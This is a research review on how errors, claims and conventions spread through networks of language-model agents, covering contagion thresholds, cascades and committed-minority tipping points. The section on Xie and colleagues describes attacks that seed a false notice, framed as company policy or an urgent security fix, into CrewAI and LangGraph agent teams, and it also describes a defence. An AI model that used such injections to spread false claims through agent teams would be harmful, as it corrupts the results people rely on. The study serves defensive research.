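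If each infectious agent can send only b messages in total, divided among its contacts, the condition for spread becomes qb > 1, which doesn't depend on the network. Suppose that each agent in the worked example can send four messages before correcting itself. In the equal-degree network, it sends one to each contact. A hub sends an average of 4/103 of a message to each of its 103 contacts. Either agent persuades 4q others on average, so both networks have a threshold of q = 0.25 instead of thresholds that differ sevenfold. A claim in a public post is more like the case without this limit, because one post can reach every reader.

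Networks with the same fixed budget can still differ in how likely an outbreak is. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents on networks where every agent had the same number of links, and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents became infectious. With a fixed budget and qb = 1.2, the chance of an outbreak ranged from 16% to 28% depending on the number of links per agent. With fixed traffic per link and q = 2/3, the chance rose from 27% at 16 links per agent to 58% at 30. They did not simulate networks with hubs.

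A drawback of having fewer links is that agents can compare fewer answers. If each of the 32 agents is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With τ = 0.12, no network that meets this 90% target can stop the initial spread once q reaches about 0.52. Voting would be less accurate if the agents shared errors.

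### Errors seeded in teams of language models

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested whether an error spreads further when it starts at a hub. They built star-shaped teams of four agents with two toolkits, CrewAI and LangGraph. The hub in CrewAI is a manager that gives workers instructions and collects their results, while in LangGraph it is a supervisor that chooses which worker acts next. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and they counted an agent as infected if its output relied on the notice.

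| Team | Infection from the hub | Infection from a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.29 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.31 |

The paper does not state how many runs produced these figures, and the gap is too large for the shape of the network to explain. If both directions of a link worked equally well, an error from the hub could reach four agents in one step, counting the agent where it started, and an error from a worker could reach two. The ratio would therefore be at most 2 and would fall as the error spread further. The figures for workers are also below 25%, the share that one infected agent makes up in a team of four. If the percentages count agents, the seeded worker often did not repeat the notice. The LangGraph supervisor may not have called on it, and workers in both teams have to follow the hub's instructions. The comparison therefore measures the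 effects of the hub's position and its authority together.

In a separate test of the spreading model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which others repeated it. They ran 20 five-round trials on each network. The estimated chance that one contact passed on the codeword was 67% in a star, 92% in a one-way chain and 37% in a complete network. An infected agent dropped the codeword in at most 2.5% of rounds. The chance per contact therefore seems to depend on the network, although the model treats it as a property of the agents. One possible reason is that an agent reading four messages pays less attention to each.

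Agents in these teams recover so rarely that the threshold has almost no bearing on them. The condition for growth is that the chance of transmission per contact, multiplied by the network's largest eigenvalue, exceeds the recovery rate. A one-way chain has an eigenvalue of zero because nothing returns to an earlier agent, so the condition predicts no sustained growth. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain. An error that cannot persist in a pipeline can still pass through all of it once, which may be enough to spoil the result.

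Later attacks show that teams with the same network can behave very differently. The LangGraph and CrewAI teams were both four-agent stars. When the attacker presented a false claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, the claim ended up in 98% to 100% of final results from LangGraph, but in only 32% to 52% of those from CrewAI, with 60 runs for each combination of task type and attack. How a toolkit passes on messages may matter as much as which agents are linked.

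The same paper offers some evidence for protecting hubs. Its defence splits messages into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. In LangGraph, when the attacker cited company policy, 58% of final results were free of the false claim if the defence let uncertain claims through with a warning. The figure was 86% if it fully checked uncertain claims from hubs and 85% if it checked those from all agents. But checking only hubs used about as much text as checking all agents, because almost everything in a star passes through the hub. Checking hubs made little or no difference against the other two types of attack, and the experiment did not test checking random agents for comparison.

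Niu and colleagues tested the effect of adding links among six agents running grok-4.3, seeding one false claim in each of 36 tasks. On average, 0.67 neighbours accepted the claim when agents had two links, 1.33 when they had four and 1.67 when they had five, or one-third of exposed neighbours in each case. The design fixed that share, because the prompt gave the false report a reliability of 0.80 and only two of the six agents had a less reliable source of their own. The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents, but it does not measure how readily agents believe false claims in ordinary use.

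Errors can also shrink as they pass between agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents, in which each agent saw all the earlier answers. The score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27 over three agents. When individual claims passed from one agent to the next, they were corrected or weakened in 54.6% of transitions and amplified in 7.3%. Some of the improvement came from deleting material, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

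The difference from Xie and colleagues' results may come from the kind of error. The agents in the chains answered questions about subjects such as photosynthesis and DNA, where a later agent can recognize a mistake from its own knowledge, which it cannot do with a notice about where a project keeps its data. Roughly 30% of the tracked claims in the chains survived the step from one agent to the next unchanged or stronger. If the same share survived in a wider network, each agent would need more than three readers for such errors to multiply.

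## What changes when agents need several contacts to be persuaded?

An agent that cannot check a project's new data address may act on the first message that gives it. The same agent might not repeat an unlikely claim, or abandon a file format that everyone uses, until several of its contacts have done so. Spread that requires several contacts is called complex contagion, and network features that help a behavior spread when one contact is enough can slow or stop complex contagion.

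Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion complex when its spread depends on the number of sources rather than the number of exposures. If a disease has a 10% chance of passing at each meeting, ten meetings with one carrier give a 65% chance of infection, so a single carrier can be enough. A complex contagion would not spread from a single contact, however often that contact repeated it. Centola and Macy give several reasons why people behave this way, including that an odd story is more credible when several people tell it and that some innovations become less costly once others have adopted them.

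### The threshold model

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) introduced the standard model. Each agent has a threshold φ, the share of its contacts that must adopt something before it does. Agents never reverse an adoption. An agent with k contacts needs only one adopter among them if φ is at most 1/k, and Watts calls such agents vulnerable. With a threshold of 0.25, an agent with four contacts is vulnerable, but an agent with five needs two adopters.

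In a large, sparse random network, a cascade that starts from one agent can grow at first only through vulnerable agents, because hardly anyone else has two adopting contacts yet. A randomly chosen link leads to an agent with k contacts with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩, where P(k) is the share of agents with k contacts and ⟨k⟩ is the mean. If that agent is vulnerable, it adopts and exposes its other k − 1 contacts. A small start can therefore set off a large cascade if

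Σₖ k(k − 1)vₖP(k) / ⟨k⟩ > 1

where vₖ is the share of agents with k contacts that are vulnerable. This is Watts's cascade condition, and the left-hand side is a growth factor.

The two networks of 1,000 agents used earlier for epidemic thresholds show that the effect of hubs depends on the rule of adoption. If every agent has a threshold of 0.25 and four contacts, all are vulnerable to a single adopter and the growth factor is 3. If the threshold stays the same but ten hubs have 103 contacts each and the other 990 agents have three, each hub needs 26 adopters. About a quarter of all links then lead to a hub that one adopter cannot persuade, and the rest lead to agents with only two further contacts, so the growth factor falls to about 1.5. The same ten hubs made a contagion that needs only one contact much more likely to persist.

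Watts found more generally that heavy-tailed networks were much less prone to cascades from a random starting agent than random networks with the same mean degree. But the comparison can reverse at particular thresholds. If φ is 0.3 in the example, agents with four contacts need two adopters, so the equal-degree network has no vulnerable agents. Agents with three contacts still need only one, and the network with hubs keeps its growth factor of 1.5.

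Adding links can also prevent cascades. With a threshold of 0.18, large cascades were possible only when agents averaged between about one and six contacts. Below that range, the network is split into disconnected groups, and above it, most agents have too many contacts for one adopter to convert them. Near the upper limit, cascades are very rare but reach almost every agent. In a network of 1,000 agents averaging 6.14 contacts, one of 1,000 random starts produced a cascade across the whole network, and the rest died out quickly. Anyone who tested such a population 100 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no large cascade.

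A hub is hard to persuade under this rule, but it makes a good starting point. If the connected cluster of vulnerable agents contains a share S of the network, a starting agent with k contacts has at least one contact in that cluster with probability 1 − (1 − S)ᵏ. When S is 2%, the probability is 8% for an agent with four contacts and 88% for a hub with 103. The hub's advantage is greatest in networks where a few agents have far more contacts than average.

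### Why long-range links can fail

In the network of two 50-agent groups joined by one link, if agents adopt something only after two of their contacts have, it spreads throughout one group but does not reach the other. Whether a second or third link would change this depends on where the links end.

Centola and Macy measure a bridge by its width, the number of links between two neighbourhoods. If each agent needs a adopters, the first agent on the far side needs a links from the near side. The second needs a − 1, because the first now counts as one of its adopting contacts, and so on. The narrowest bridge that works therefore has

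a + (a − 1) + … + 1 = a(a + 1)/2

links, which is one link for a simple contagion, three if agents need two adopters and six if they need three. In the two-group example, three links are enough if two of them end at the same agent and the third ends at another agent in its group. If the three links end at three different agents, each has only one adopting contact and nobody adopts.

This is why a long-range link, which connects distant parts of a network, can speed up a simple contagion without helping a complex one. It can also hinder the complex contagion if it replaces a local link. Suppose agents stand in a ring, each linked to the two nearest on either side. The bridge between neighbourhoods is three links wide, the minimum for a contagion that needs two adopters, so moving any one of those links to a distant agent stops the contagion at that point. If each agent has ten contacts instead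 of four, the bridge has 15 links, 12 more than the contagion needs.

Centola and Macy also simulated grids of 40,000 agents with eight contacts each, and replaced some of the local links with random ones. A little rewiring made no difference to a contagion that needed two adopters. More rewiring sped it up, because enough random links form some wide bridges. Beyond about 10% of links, however, the contagion began to fail abruptly. On a clustered heavy-tailed network of the same size, rewiring just over 0.1% of links stopped it almost entirely. Most agents in that network have few contacts, so their bridges can't lose a link and still carry the contagion. Hubs don't make up for this, because a hub that adopts still counts as only one adopter to each of its contacts.

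Wide bridges can span long distances on sites like Facebook, according to a review chapter on the website of Centola's research group. Agents on a shared platform could form long, wide bridges just as easily.

Centola tested the theory on people in 2010, in *The spread of behavior in an online social network experiment*. The behaviour spread farther and faster through clustered networks than through random ones, as he had predicted.

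### Reach against reinforcement

Later work suggests that this advantage is much narrower. In Watts's model, an agent never adopts below its threshold and always adopts above it. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, replaced these fixed outcomes with probabilities. In their model, each new adopter an agent meets has a base probability of persuading it until the agent has met a set number of adopters, and a higher probability after that.

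Suppose every agent has six contacts, three linked agents start as adopters, and the chance of persuading an agent rises to 80% once three of its contacts have adopted. In a random network, the three starters have 14 other contacts, each linked to only one starter. In a clustered ring, they have only six other contacts, but two of these are linked to all three starters, two are linked to two, and two are linked to one. The expected number of new adopters in the first step follows from these counts and the chance of persuasion at each number of adopting contacts.

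| Base rate | Random network | Clustered ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 3.9 |

Clustered networks easily outperform random ones if one contact never persuades anybody. At a base rate of 20%, the two perform almost equally, even though the third contact is four times as persuasive as the first. Wan and colleagues found that, over complete runs, clustered networks beat random ones by a margin of 5% in at most 22% of the combinations of rates they examined. The advantage shrank further when adopters stayed influential longer, when agents had more contacts, or when reinforcement required more adopters.

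*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) had already found that a little randomness in adoption reverses the older advice to close triangles. It recommends that anyone who wants something to spread create long links instead.

These results suggest that clustering matters for AI agents only if they almost always refuse after one contact and almost always agree after several. A forum post can also stay readable for days, which gives its author a long period of influence. Researchers can measure whether agents respond this sharply to repeated contact.

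### How groups help a cascade start

Dividing a population into groups has two opposite effects on a complex contagion. Early adopters in a tight group reinforce one another, but they have fewer links through which to persuade other groups. Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) found in *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion* that a moderate division lets a cascade start in one group and then cross to the next.

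The simulations had about 131,000 agents in two equal groups. Agents had 20 contacts on average and a threshold of 0.4. All the starting adopters were in one group. In the clearest case, they made up 17% of the population, or 34% of their own group.

An agent in that group with exactly 20 contacts needs nine adopters among them to exceed the threshold. If all its links stay inside the group, it has at least nine about 21% of the time. If half its links go to the other group, the chance falls to 0.3%, and the cascade never starts. Once the first group has adopted, the cascade still has to spread to the second. If 5% of links run between the groups, almost no second-group agent with 20 contacts has nine of them in the first group. If 22% do, nearly 2% of these agents have nine, and they can restart the cascade in their own group.

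The cascade needed the fewest starting adopters when about 22% of links ran between groups. When starting adopters made up 10% of the population, the cascade failed however the researchers arranged the links. At 13%, it could fill the first group but never spread beyond it. *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* (2019) found that a moderate division into groups also gives the fastest spread, although the best degree of division depends on the number of starting adopters and the desired cascade size.

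Moltbook's comment network has a modularity of about 0.30, close to the 0.28 of two equal groups with 22% of links between them. This doesn't mean that Moltbook is equally suited to such a cascade, because its network has many groups and more than two-thirds of its links join different ones.

### An S-shaped response

All these models assume a rule for how an agent's contacts affect whether it adopts. With a language model, researchers can measure this response function directly by describing an agent's contacts in a prompt and recording how often it adopts.

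Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, asked an agent running on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to adopt or decline claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. They told the agent how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim and that the others had not weighed in. They then calculated the probability of adoption for every number of accepting peers from zero to ten, using the model's internal scores for the two answer words.

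The resulting curve was S-shaped, staying low for a few peers and then rising steeply. Its midpoint depended on the claim and on who supported it. For a plausible temperature, the midpoint was three peers if they were experts and 9.4 (interpolated between whole numbers) if they were known for spreading rumours. For a larger model, Mistral 7B, the midpoint with ordinary peers was 2.1 for a claim of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.

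The prompt probably accounts for part of the S-shape. The standard instructions included the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", which is close to a threshold rule. Agents told to be highly trusting adopted a claim after one peer accepted it, and agents told to be highly sceptical never adopted it. The experiment shows that these models can follow a threshold rule and that the rule's midpoint shifts sensibly with the evidence. It doesn't show that an agent without such instructions would have a threshold.

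#### Thirty agents on two networks

Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents on networks where agents had six contacts on average. They started with 12% of the agents as believers, used a claim of 36°C, and let the undecided agents decide again at each of 15 steps. Over 100 runs on each network, an average of 67% of agents ended up believing the claim on a clustered ring and 43% on a random network. A run on the clustered ring ended with more believers than a run on the random network about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. The clustered ring also averaged more believers with Mistral (83% against 65%) and with claims about commuting times (62% against 48%), though the differences were smaller.

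This agrees with the theory of complex contagion, though the paper acknowledges that clustering is an advantage only under certain conditions. Two features of the design favour clustering. First, the experiment used a claim chosen to be on the borderline between spreading to everyone and dying out, where the network can make the most difference. Second, any network of 30 agents with six contacts each is compact, so random links cannot extend an agent's reach very far. They would be more useful in a population of thousands.

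Repeated decisions, however, should have worked against clustering. If an agent with one believing contact had a 2% chance of adopting the claim at each step, it would have a 26% chance over 15 steps, enough for the claim to spread through single contacts. The clustered networks did better anyway, so agents must have responded very weakly to a single believer.

The prompt always describes ten peers, however many contacts an agent actually has. An agent with two believers among six contacts therefore gets the same text as one with 20 among 60. This builds in Watts's assumption that only the share of believers matters, so the experiment cannot test it.

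#### Agreement that outlasts the pressure

In another experiment, agents could also give up a belief. The researchers raised the share of permanent believers in the population from zero to 40%, then lowered it back to zero. It took a considerable share of permanent believers to establish the claim, but once every agent believed it, they all kept believing it after the last permanent believer was gone. The gap between the share needed to establish a claim and the share needed to sustain it was widest for the least plausible claim, because that claim was the hardest to establish and persisted just as well as the others.

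The agreement persists because each agent in a fully agreeing population reads in its prompt that all ten peers still accept the claim, so it has little reason to abandon it. A well-established error in a shared memory might survive in the same way after its source is removed. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that agreement is much harder to remove than to create, but they tested only what happens when support ends. No agent argued against the claim, none saw a forecast, and the day in question never arrived, so a single contrary thermometer reading might still have been enough to end the agreement.

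### Hubs that need a smaller share

A threshold can be a share of contacts or a fixed number of them, and the choice matters most for hubs. If agents adopt when 30% of their contacts have, an agent with 20 contacts needs six adopters and one with 152 needs 46. If six adopters are enough for any agent, a hub will usually be among the first to adopt because it has so many contacts who might. The classical expectation that hubs resist complex contagion comes from the share rule. Centola and Macy compare a hub to a well-connected manager who hears about an innovation early but adopts it late because most of the manager's contacts haven't adopted it.

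Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured which rule agents follow. They used Mistral 7B and four political posts: two on migration, one on defunding the police and one on gun rights. The prompt told an agent that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post and asked whether to repost it. They tested 147 values of k, from 1 to 155, and ran the prompt 200 times for each combination of m and k, which took about two million queries per post.

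The agents followed neither rule. The table shows the point at which an agent becomes more likely than not to repost in a single decision. The ranges cover the four posts.

| Contacts | Half-way share | Adopters this requires | Adopters under a fixed 30% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28 to 0.34 | about 6 to 7 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.18 to 0.29 | about 9 to 15 | 15 |
| 152 | 0.08 to 0.12 | about 12 to 18 | 46 |

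From the first row to the last, the number of contacts rises almost eightfold, but the number of adopters required only doubles or triples. A hub with 152 contacts needs between a quarter and two-fifths of the adopters that a fixed 30% rule would require. It is a little harder to persuade than an agent with 20 contacts in terms of the number of adopters needed, but it needs a much smaller share of its contacts to adopt than other agents do. When 12% of every agent's contacts have adopted, the hub is at or past the half-way point for all four posts, while an agent with 20 contacts is far short of it.

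Repeated decisions weaken the resistance of hubs further. In the simulated cascades, an agent that declined got another chance whenever one more of its contacts reposted. If f(m, k) is the chance of reposting in one decision, the chance that an agent has reposted by the time m contacts have is

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

If an agent's chances of reposting at its first four decisions were 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, it would have reposted by the fourth decision 52% of the time, even though no single chance was above 30%. A hub makes many more of these decisions than other agents do before a given share of its contacts has adopted.

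#### Do hubs then help the cascade?

Baumann and Starnini ran the cascades with 1,000 agents on three kinds of network, calling a model for every decision. For all four posts, a cascade needed fewer starting adopters on a heavy-tailed network with a mean degree of about six than on a random network with a mean degree of five. According to the theory they fitted, a cascade needed 4% to 13% of agents as starting adopters to reach half the population on the heavy-tailed network, and 6% to 21% on the random one.

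This result is the opposite of the tendency Watts described, but it is only weak evidence that early adoption by hubs is the cause. The networks differ slightly in mean degree, and Watts started his cascades from a single agent. A better test would rerun the same cascades with a fixed 30% rule for the hubs only.

Very large hubs were also rare. On average, 0.04% of agents in the heavy-tailed networks had 100 or more contacts, which is fewer than one such agent for every two networks. Agents with three to five contacts made up 71% of the population. They typically needed two of their contacts to repost the post about limiting migration before they would, so a repost from a hub was usually not enough on its own.

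The prompt may also make hubs more responsive than they would be in practice, because it gives an agent with 152 contacts an exact count without requiring it to read their posts. Baumann and Starnini cite evidence that well-connected people on Twitter are less likely to share any given message because their attention is divided among more messages. An agent that has to read its contacts' posts might behave the same way, while one on a platform that displays a running total would be closer to the experiment. The agents also had no memory and were told to maximize engagement, which may have made them more likely to repost.

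#### The same network, a different post

The content of a post can determine whether it spreads by simple or complex contagion. When one of an agent's three contacts had reposted a message, the agent reposted the one on gun rights 82% of the time and each of the others at most 23% of the time. Wording also mattered. When one of two contacts had reposted, an agent reposted "Migration must be limited" 41% of the time and "Migration must be stopped" 4% of the time.

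On a sparse random network with an average of two contacts per agent, the growth factor in Watts's condition was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the rest. None exceeds 1, so a single starting agent should not set off a large cascade. But the gun post's factor was close enough to 1 that about 16 starting adopters among 1,000 agents spread it to roughly 73% of the population. Two of the other posts needed around 200 starting adopters to reach half, and the one about stopping migration did not reach half even with 300.

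### Why an average response gives the wrong cascade

Applying one response curve to every agent can underestimate how many agents it takes to set off a large cascade, though a single curve would be much less work to measure. Baumann and Starnini tested this shortcut by averaging their curves over all the numbers of contacts that occurred in a network. On the heavy-tailed network, the averaged curve predicted that 1% of agents or fewer could set off a large cascade, when at least 4% were needed.

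The average is misleading because it gives every number of contacts equal weight. Agents with ten or more contacts are only 11% of the population, but they account for 94% of the curves in the average because their numbers of contacts vary so widely. The average curve therefore resembles the response of a hub. For the post about limiting migration, it reaches even odds when 20% of contacts have reposted, while agents with three to five contacts need between 37% and 46%.

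Weighting the curves reduced the error of the plain average but did not eliminate it. Over the four posts and three networks, the plain average misjudged the final size of a cascade by an average of 14% of the population. Weighting each curve by the number of agents it applies to reduced the error to 9%, and weighting it by the number of links that lead to those agents reduced it to 7.6%. A single correction factor cannot fix every case, because the average overestimated most cascades but underestimated the gun post on the sparse network, where agents with few contacts responded unusually strongly.

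The researchers also predicted spread using the response of an agent with 155 contacts, as if they had measured it in one large group where everyone sees everyone. They predicted a large cascade in every case, even from the smallest start they tried (0.5% of agents), when they assumed that other agents respond to the same share of adopters among their contacts, but almost no spread when they assumed that agents respond to the same number of adopters. Researchers can therefore measure agents accurately in an all-to-all group and still make useless predictions for a sparse network.

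The average is exact if all agents have the same number of contacts, because there is only one curve. The naming game also avoids the problem on any network, because its prompts don't include the number of partners an agent has.

When Baumann and Starnini gave each agent the curve for its own number of contacts, their predictions closely matched the full runs. They expected this, since the agents had no other information to base a decision on. An agent with a long memory, or one that knows which contact reposted, would need a more detailed measurement. Even the simple version becomes impractical for large hubs, because the number of combinations to measure grows with the square of the largest number of contacts, and some Moltbook accounts have thousands.

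### Lower thresholds than people's

Thresholds also depend on what kind of agent is deciding. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) took two experiments first run on people and repeated them with five language models from four companies, including GPT-3.5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The human participants had chosen among energy policies in one experiment and messaging apps in the other. They saw each option's features and the percentage of peers who already supported or used it. Each simulated agent took on a real participant's age, education, income and other traits, then made the same kind of choices.

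The researchers inferred each agent's threshold from its choices with the formula

τ = (U₀ − U) / γ

where U₀ is the value the agent places on keeping things as they are, U is the value of the new option's features, and γ is the weight it gives to the share of peers who have adopted. Suppose U₀ − U is 1 and γ is 4. The threshold is then 0.25, so an agent with eight contacts needs two adopters. If γ doubles, the threshold falls to 0.125 and one adopter is enough. A stronger response to peers can turn a complex contagion into a simple one, for which wide bridges no longer matter.

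All five models had lower average thresholds than people in both experiments. Among the features that influenced the choice of energy policies, peer support had a relative importance of 13% for people, 29.5% for Claude and 51.1% for GPT-3.5. The figure for GPT-5 mini was 11.8%, slightly lower than for people, but its threshold was still lower than theirs. The result also held when the researchers varied the prompts.

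To estimate the effect on spread, they applied these thresholds to 18 friendship networks from American schools. When 1% of the population started as adopters, replacing 20% of the people with GPT-3.5 agents multiplied support for an energy policy by 1.14 and the number of people and agents switching to a new app by 2.22. These simulations used a fixed share rule for everyone. If artificial hubs need a smaller share than other agents, as Baumann and Starnini found, the increase could be larger when the agents are well connected.

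The lower thresholds apply to particular models playing particular people, and a different model or persona could change them. Banerjee and Moghaddas changed an agent from adopting after one peer to never adopting by rewriting only its description of itself.

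## Where must a minority sit to overturn a settled convention?

Once a population has settled on a word or a file format, an agent that switches alone only makes its own work harder. A committed minority can still overturn the convention if it reaches a critical mass. In well-mixed populations, the critical mass depends on the language model and the competing words. When agents interact only through fixed links, it also depends on which positions the minority holds in the network.

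### Experiments with people

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, paid online volunteers to agree on a name for a face in a picture. In each round, two neighbours in a network each typed a name without seeing the other's. They each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they did not. Players did not know how many people were in the game or how many neighbours they had.

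In some groups of 24, players formed a ring in which each had four neighbours. In others, each player had four random partners, and in the rest, anyone could meet anyone. Only the freely mixing groups agreed on a name, all within 22 rounds. On the ring and random networks, an average of a third of the players used the most popular name. Groups of 48 gave the same result, and a freely mixing group of 96 also agreed.

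Players on the ring did better at first, and some groups were matching half the time by the fourth round. Neighbours quickly found a name that worked locally and then had little reason to give it up. Players who mixed freely kept failing to match until one name took over. The games lasted only about 30 rounds, so they show that fixed partners delay agreement but not that fixed partners prevent it.

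Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, then tested how people abandon a name. They recruited 194 people for ten freely mixing groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters' confederates began entering a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the others switched. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate adopted the new name.

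The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the critical mass for these groups was probably between 21% and 25%. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not universal. In their model, each player uses the name it has seen most often in its last M meetings. The critical mass is about 24% when M = 12, which fits the players' choices well, and rises to about 40% when M = 100.

In Centola and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), a minority of less than 10% can succeed if players value the new name twice as much as the old one. If each player instead has only ten partners, the critical mass falls slightly but stays above 20%. Zhang and Lim (2013), in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*, also found that the tipping point shifts in sparse networks. The human experiment did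 not test sparse networks, because all ten of its groups mixed freely.

### Four models on four networks

Passaro and colleagues (2026) believe they are the first to measure critical mass for language-model agents on a network. Their simulated agents followed policies (stored response probabilities) that earlier researchers had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The simulations covered eleven word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

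The four networks differed in how many links agents had:

- *Well-mixed:* any agent could meet any other.
- *Most unequal:* in a population of 10,000, agents had between four and 100 links, with a mean of 8.64.
- *Nearly equal:* the minimum was again four, but 83.6% of agents had four or five links, and the mean was 4.76.
- *Equal:* every agent had exactly four links.

A population counted as agreeing once more than 98% of its recent meetings produced a match. Each run could last up to 100,000 rounds, and each round had as many meetings as there were agents.

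#### Slower agreement

QwQ, GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents agreed fastest in well-mixed populations and slowest when every agent had four links. In QwQ populations of 10,000, agreement with four links per agent took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as in a well-mixed population, depending on the word pair. With 16 links per agent, no word pair took more than 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference was at most 5%. Llama showed no consistent order, and three of its word pairs reversed the order seen in the other models.

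Lasting partnerships caused part of the delay. When the researchers kept every agent's number of links but reshuffled the partners before each meeting, agreement typically came 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases. As in the human groups, neighbours who already agree with one another can hold out against everyone else.

The simulated populations eventually reached agreement on networks where people had not, but they had far more time and only two words to choose from. The people could invent names, and every group came up with more names than it had members.

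#### A different winner

The network rarely changed which word won. The same word won on every network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. The exceptions were two GPT-4o pairs, "he" and "she" and "tall" and "short", for which the winner depended on the network. In well-mixed populations, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. With four links per agent, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. Chance cannot explain these reversals, because its effects shrink as a population grows, whereas the reversals became more consistent.

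#### Agreement that needs lasting partners

In the remaining two combinations, both word pairs tested with Llama, large well-mixed populations never agreed. For "young" and "old", populations agreed in every run on the nearly equal network and when each agent had four fixed partners. On the most unequal network, they agreed in only 7% of runs with 1,000 agents and in none with more. For "more" and "less", four fixed partners per agent produced agreement in 10% of runs with 1,000 agents, and no network produced agreement in larger populations.

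Agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled partners before every meeting, so having few links is not enough unless agents also keep the same partners. With reshuffling, the number of links per agent cancels out of the equations for the equal network, which leaves the same equation as for a well-mixed population. Lasting partners remember some of the same meetings. Two neighbours that have just matched are likely to match again, so small areas of agreement can survive long enough to spread.

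Well-mixed Llama populations may be able to agree, but only extremely slowly. With 200 agents, they took an average of 188,700 rounds to agree on "more" or "less", compared with 87 rounds when each agent had four fixed partners.

### The price of each position

To measure critical mass, Passaro and colleagues gave 10,000 agents full records of successful meetings on one word, then committed some agents to always using the other word. They defined critical mass as the smallest share of committed agents that converted the population in at least half of 200 runs. They tested each word in a pair as the starting convention and placed the committed agents at the best-connected positions, at random or at the least-connected positions.

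| Network | Position of the minority | Median critical mass | Agents out of 10,000 | Share of all link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most unequal | Hubs | 2.6% | 260 | about 16% |
| Most unequal | Random | 16.0% | 1,600 | 16% |
| Most unequal | Low-degree | 34.9% | 3,490 | about 17% |
| Nearly equal | Hubs | 6.4% | 640 | about 13% |
| Nearly equal | Random | 12.8% | 1,280 | 13% |
| Nearly equal | Low-degree | 15.4% | 1,540 | about 13% |

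In every condition, overturning the convention took no more agents when the minority sat at the hubs than when it sat at random positions, and no more at random positions than at low-degree ones. On the most unequal network, the median number of agents needed at the hubs was about a sixth of the median at random positions.

The last column, calculated here from the degree distributions, suggests a simple reason. Each meeting in the simulation begins with a randomly chosen link, so an agent with k links takes part in an average of

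2k / ⟨k⟩

meetings per round, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of links. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have 54.8 links on average, which gives them about 12.7 meetings per round. An agent with four or five links has about one. The 260 hubs therefore take part in as many meetings as 1,600 random agents or about 3,500 low-degree ones.

If partners were reshuffled before every meeting, only the minority's share of link ends would matter in the equations, because that share would be the chance that an agent's next partner is committed, wherever the minority sits. With lasting partners, this rule is only approximate. In the easier direction for QwQ's pair "wife" and "husband", the minority needed about 29% of link ends when placed at the hubs, 22% at random positions and 19% at low-degree positions.

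Passaro and colleagues measured critical mass only in populations of 10,000 agents. In a population of 100,000, their method for generating networks allows hubs with up to 316 links. If a minority in that larger population still needed 16% of all link ends, placing about 1.4% of agents at the hubs would be enough.

#### Why the means are higher

On the most unequal network, the mean critical mass was 9.0% for a minority at the hubs, 21.1% for one placed at random and 36.6% for one at low-degree positions. By this measure, a minority at the hubs needs a little less than half as many agents as one placed at random, rather than a sixth as many.

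A few extreme cases raise the means. For three QwQ word pairs, one word is overturned only when at least 97.7% of the population is committed to the other, even if the committed agents occupy the hubs first. Excluding these three of the 88 values would lower the mean for hub placement to about 5.9%. This is still more than twice the median, because other conventions are also much harder to overturn than the typical one.

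The median is a better guide to a typical convention, but an operator protecting a particular convention would need the figure for that convention. The search was also accurate only to about one percentage point, which hardly matters for a value of 34.9% but is a large margin of error for one of 2.6%.

### Where Llama reverses the order

Placing the minority at random makes it possible to compare the fixed networks with a well-mixed population. The table gives the median critical mass for each model. "Preferred" means the settled word is the one that usually wins in a well-mixed population, and "other" means the one that usually loses.

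| Model | Settled word | Equal, four links | Nearly equal | Most unequal | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Preferred | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Other | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Preferred | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ | Preferred | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ | Other | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
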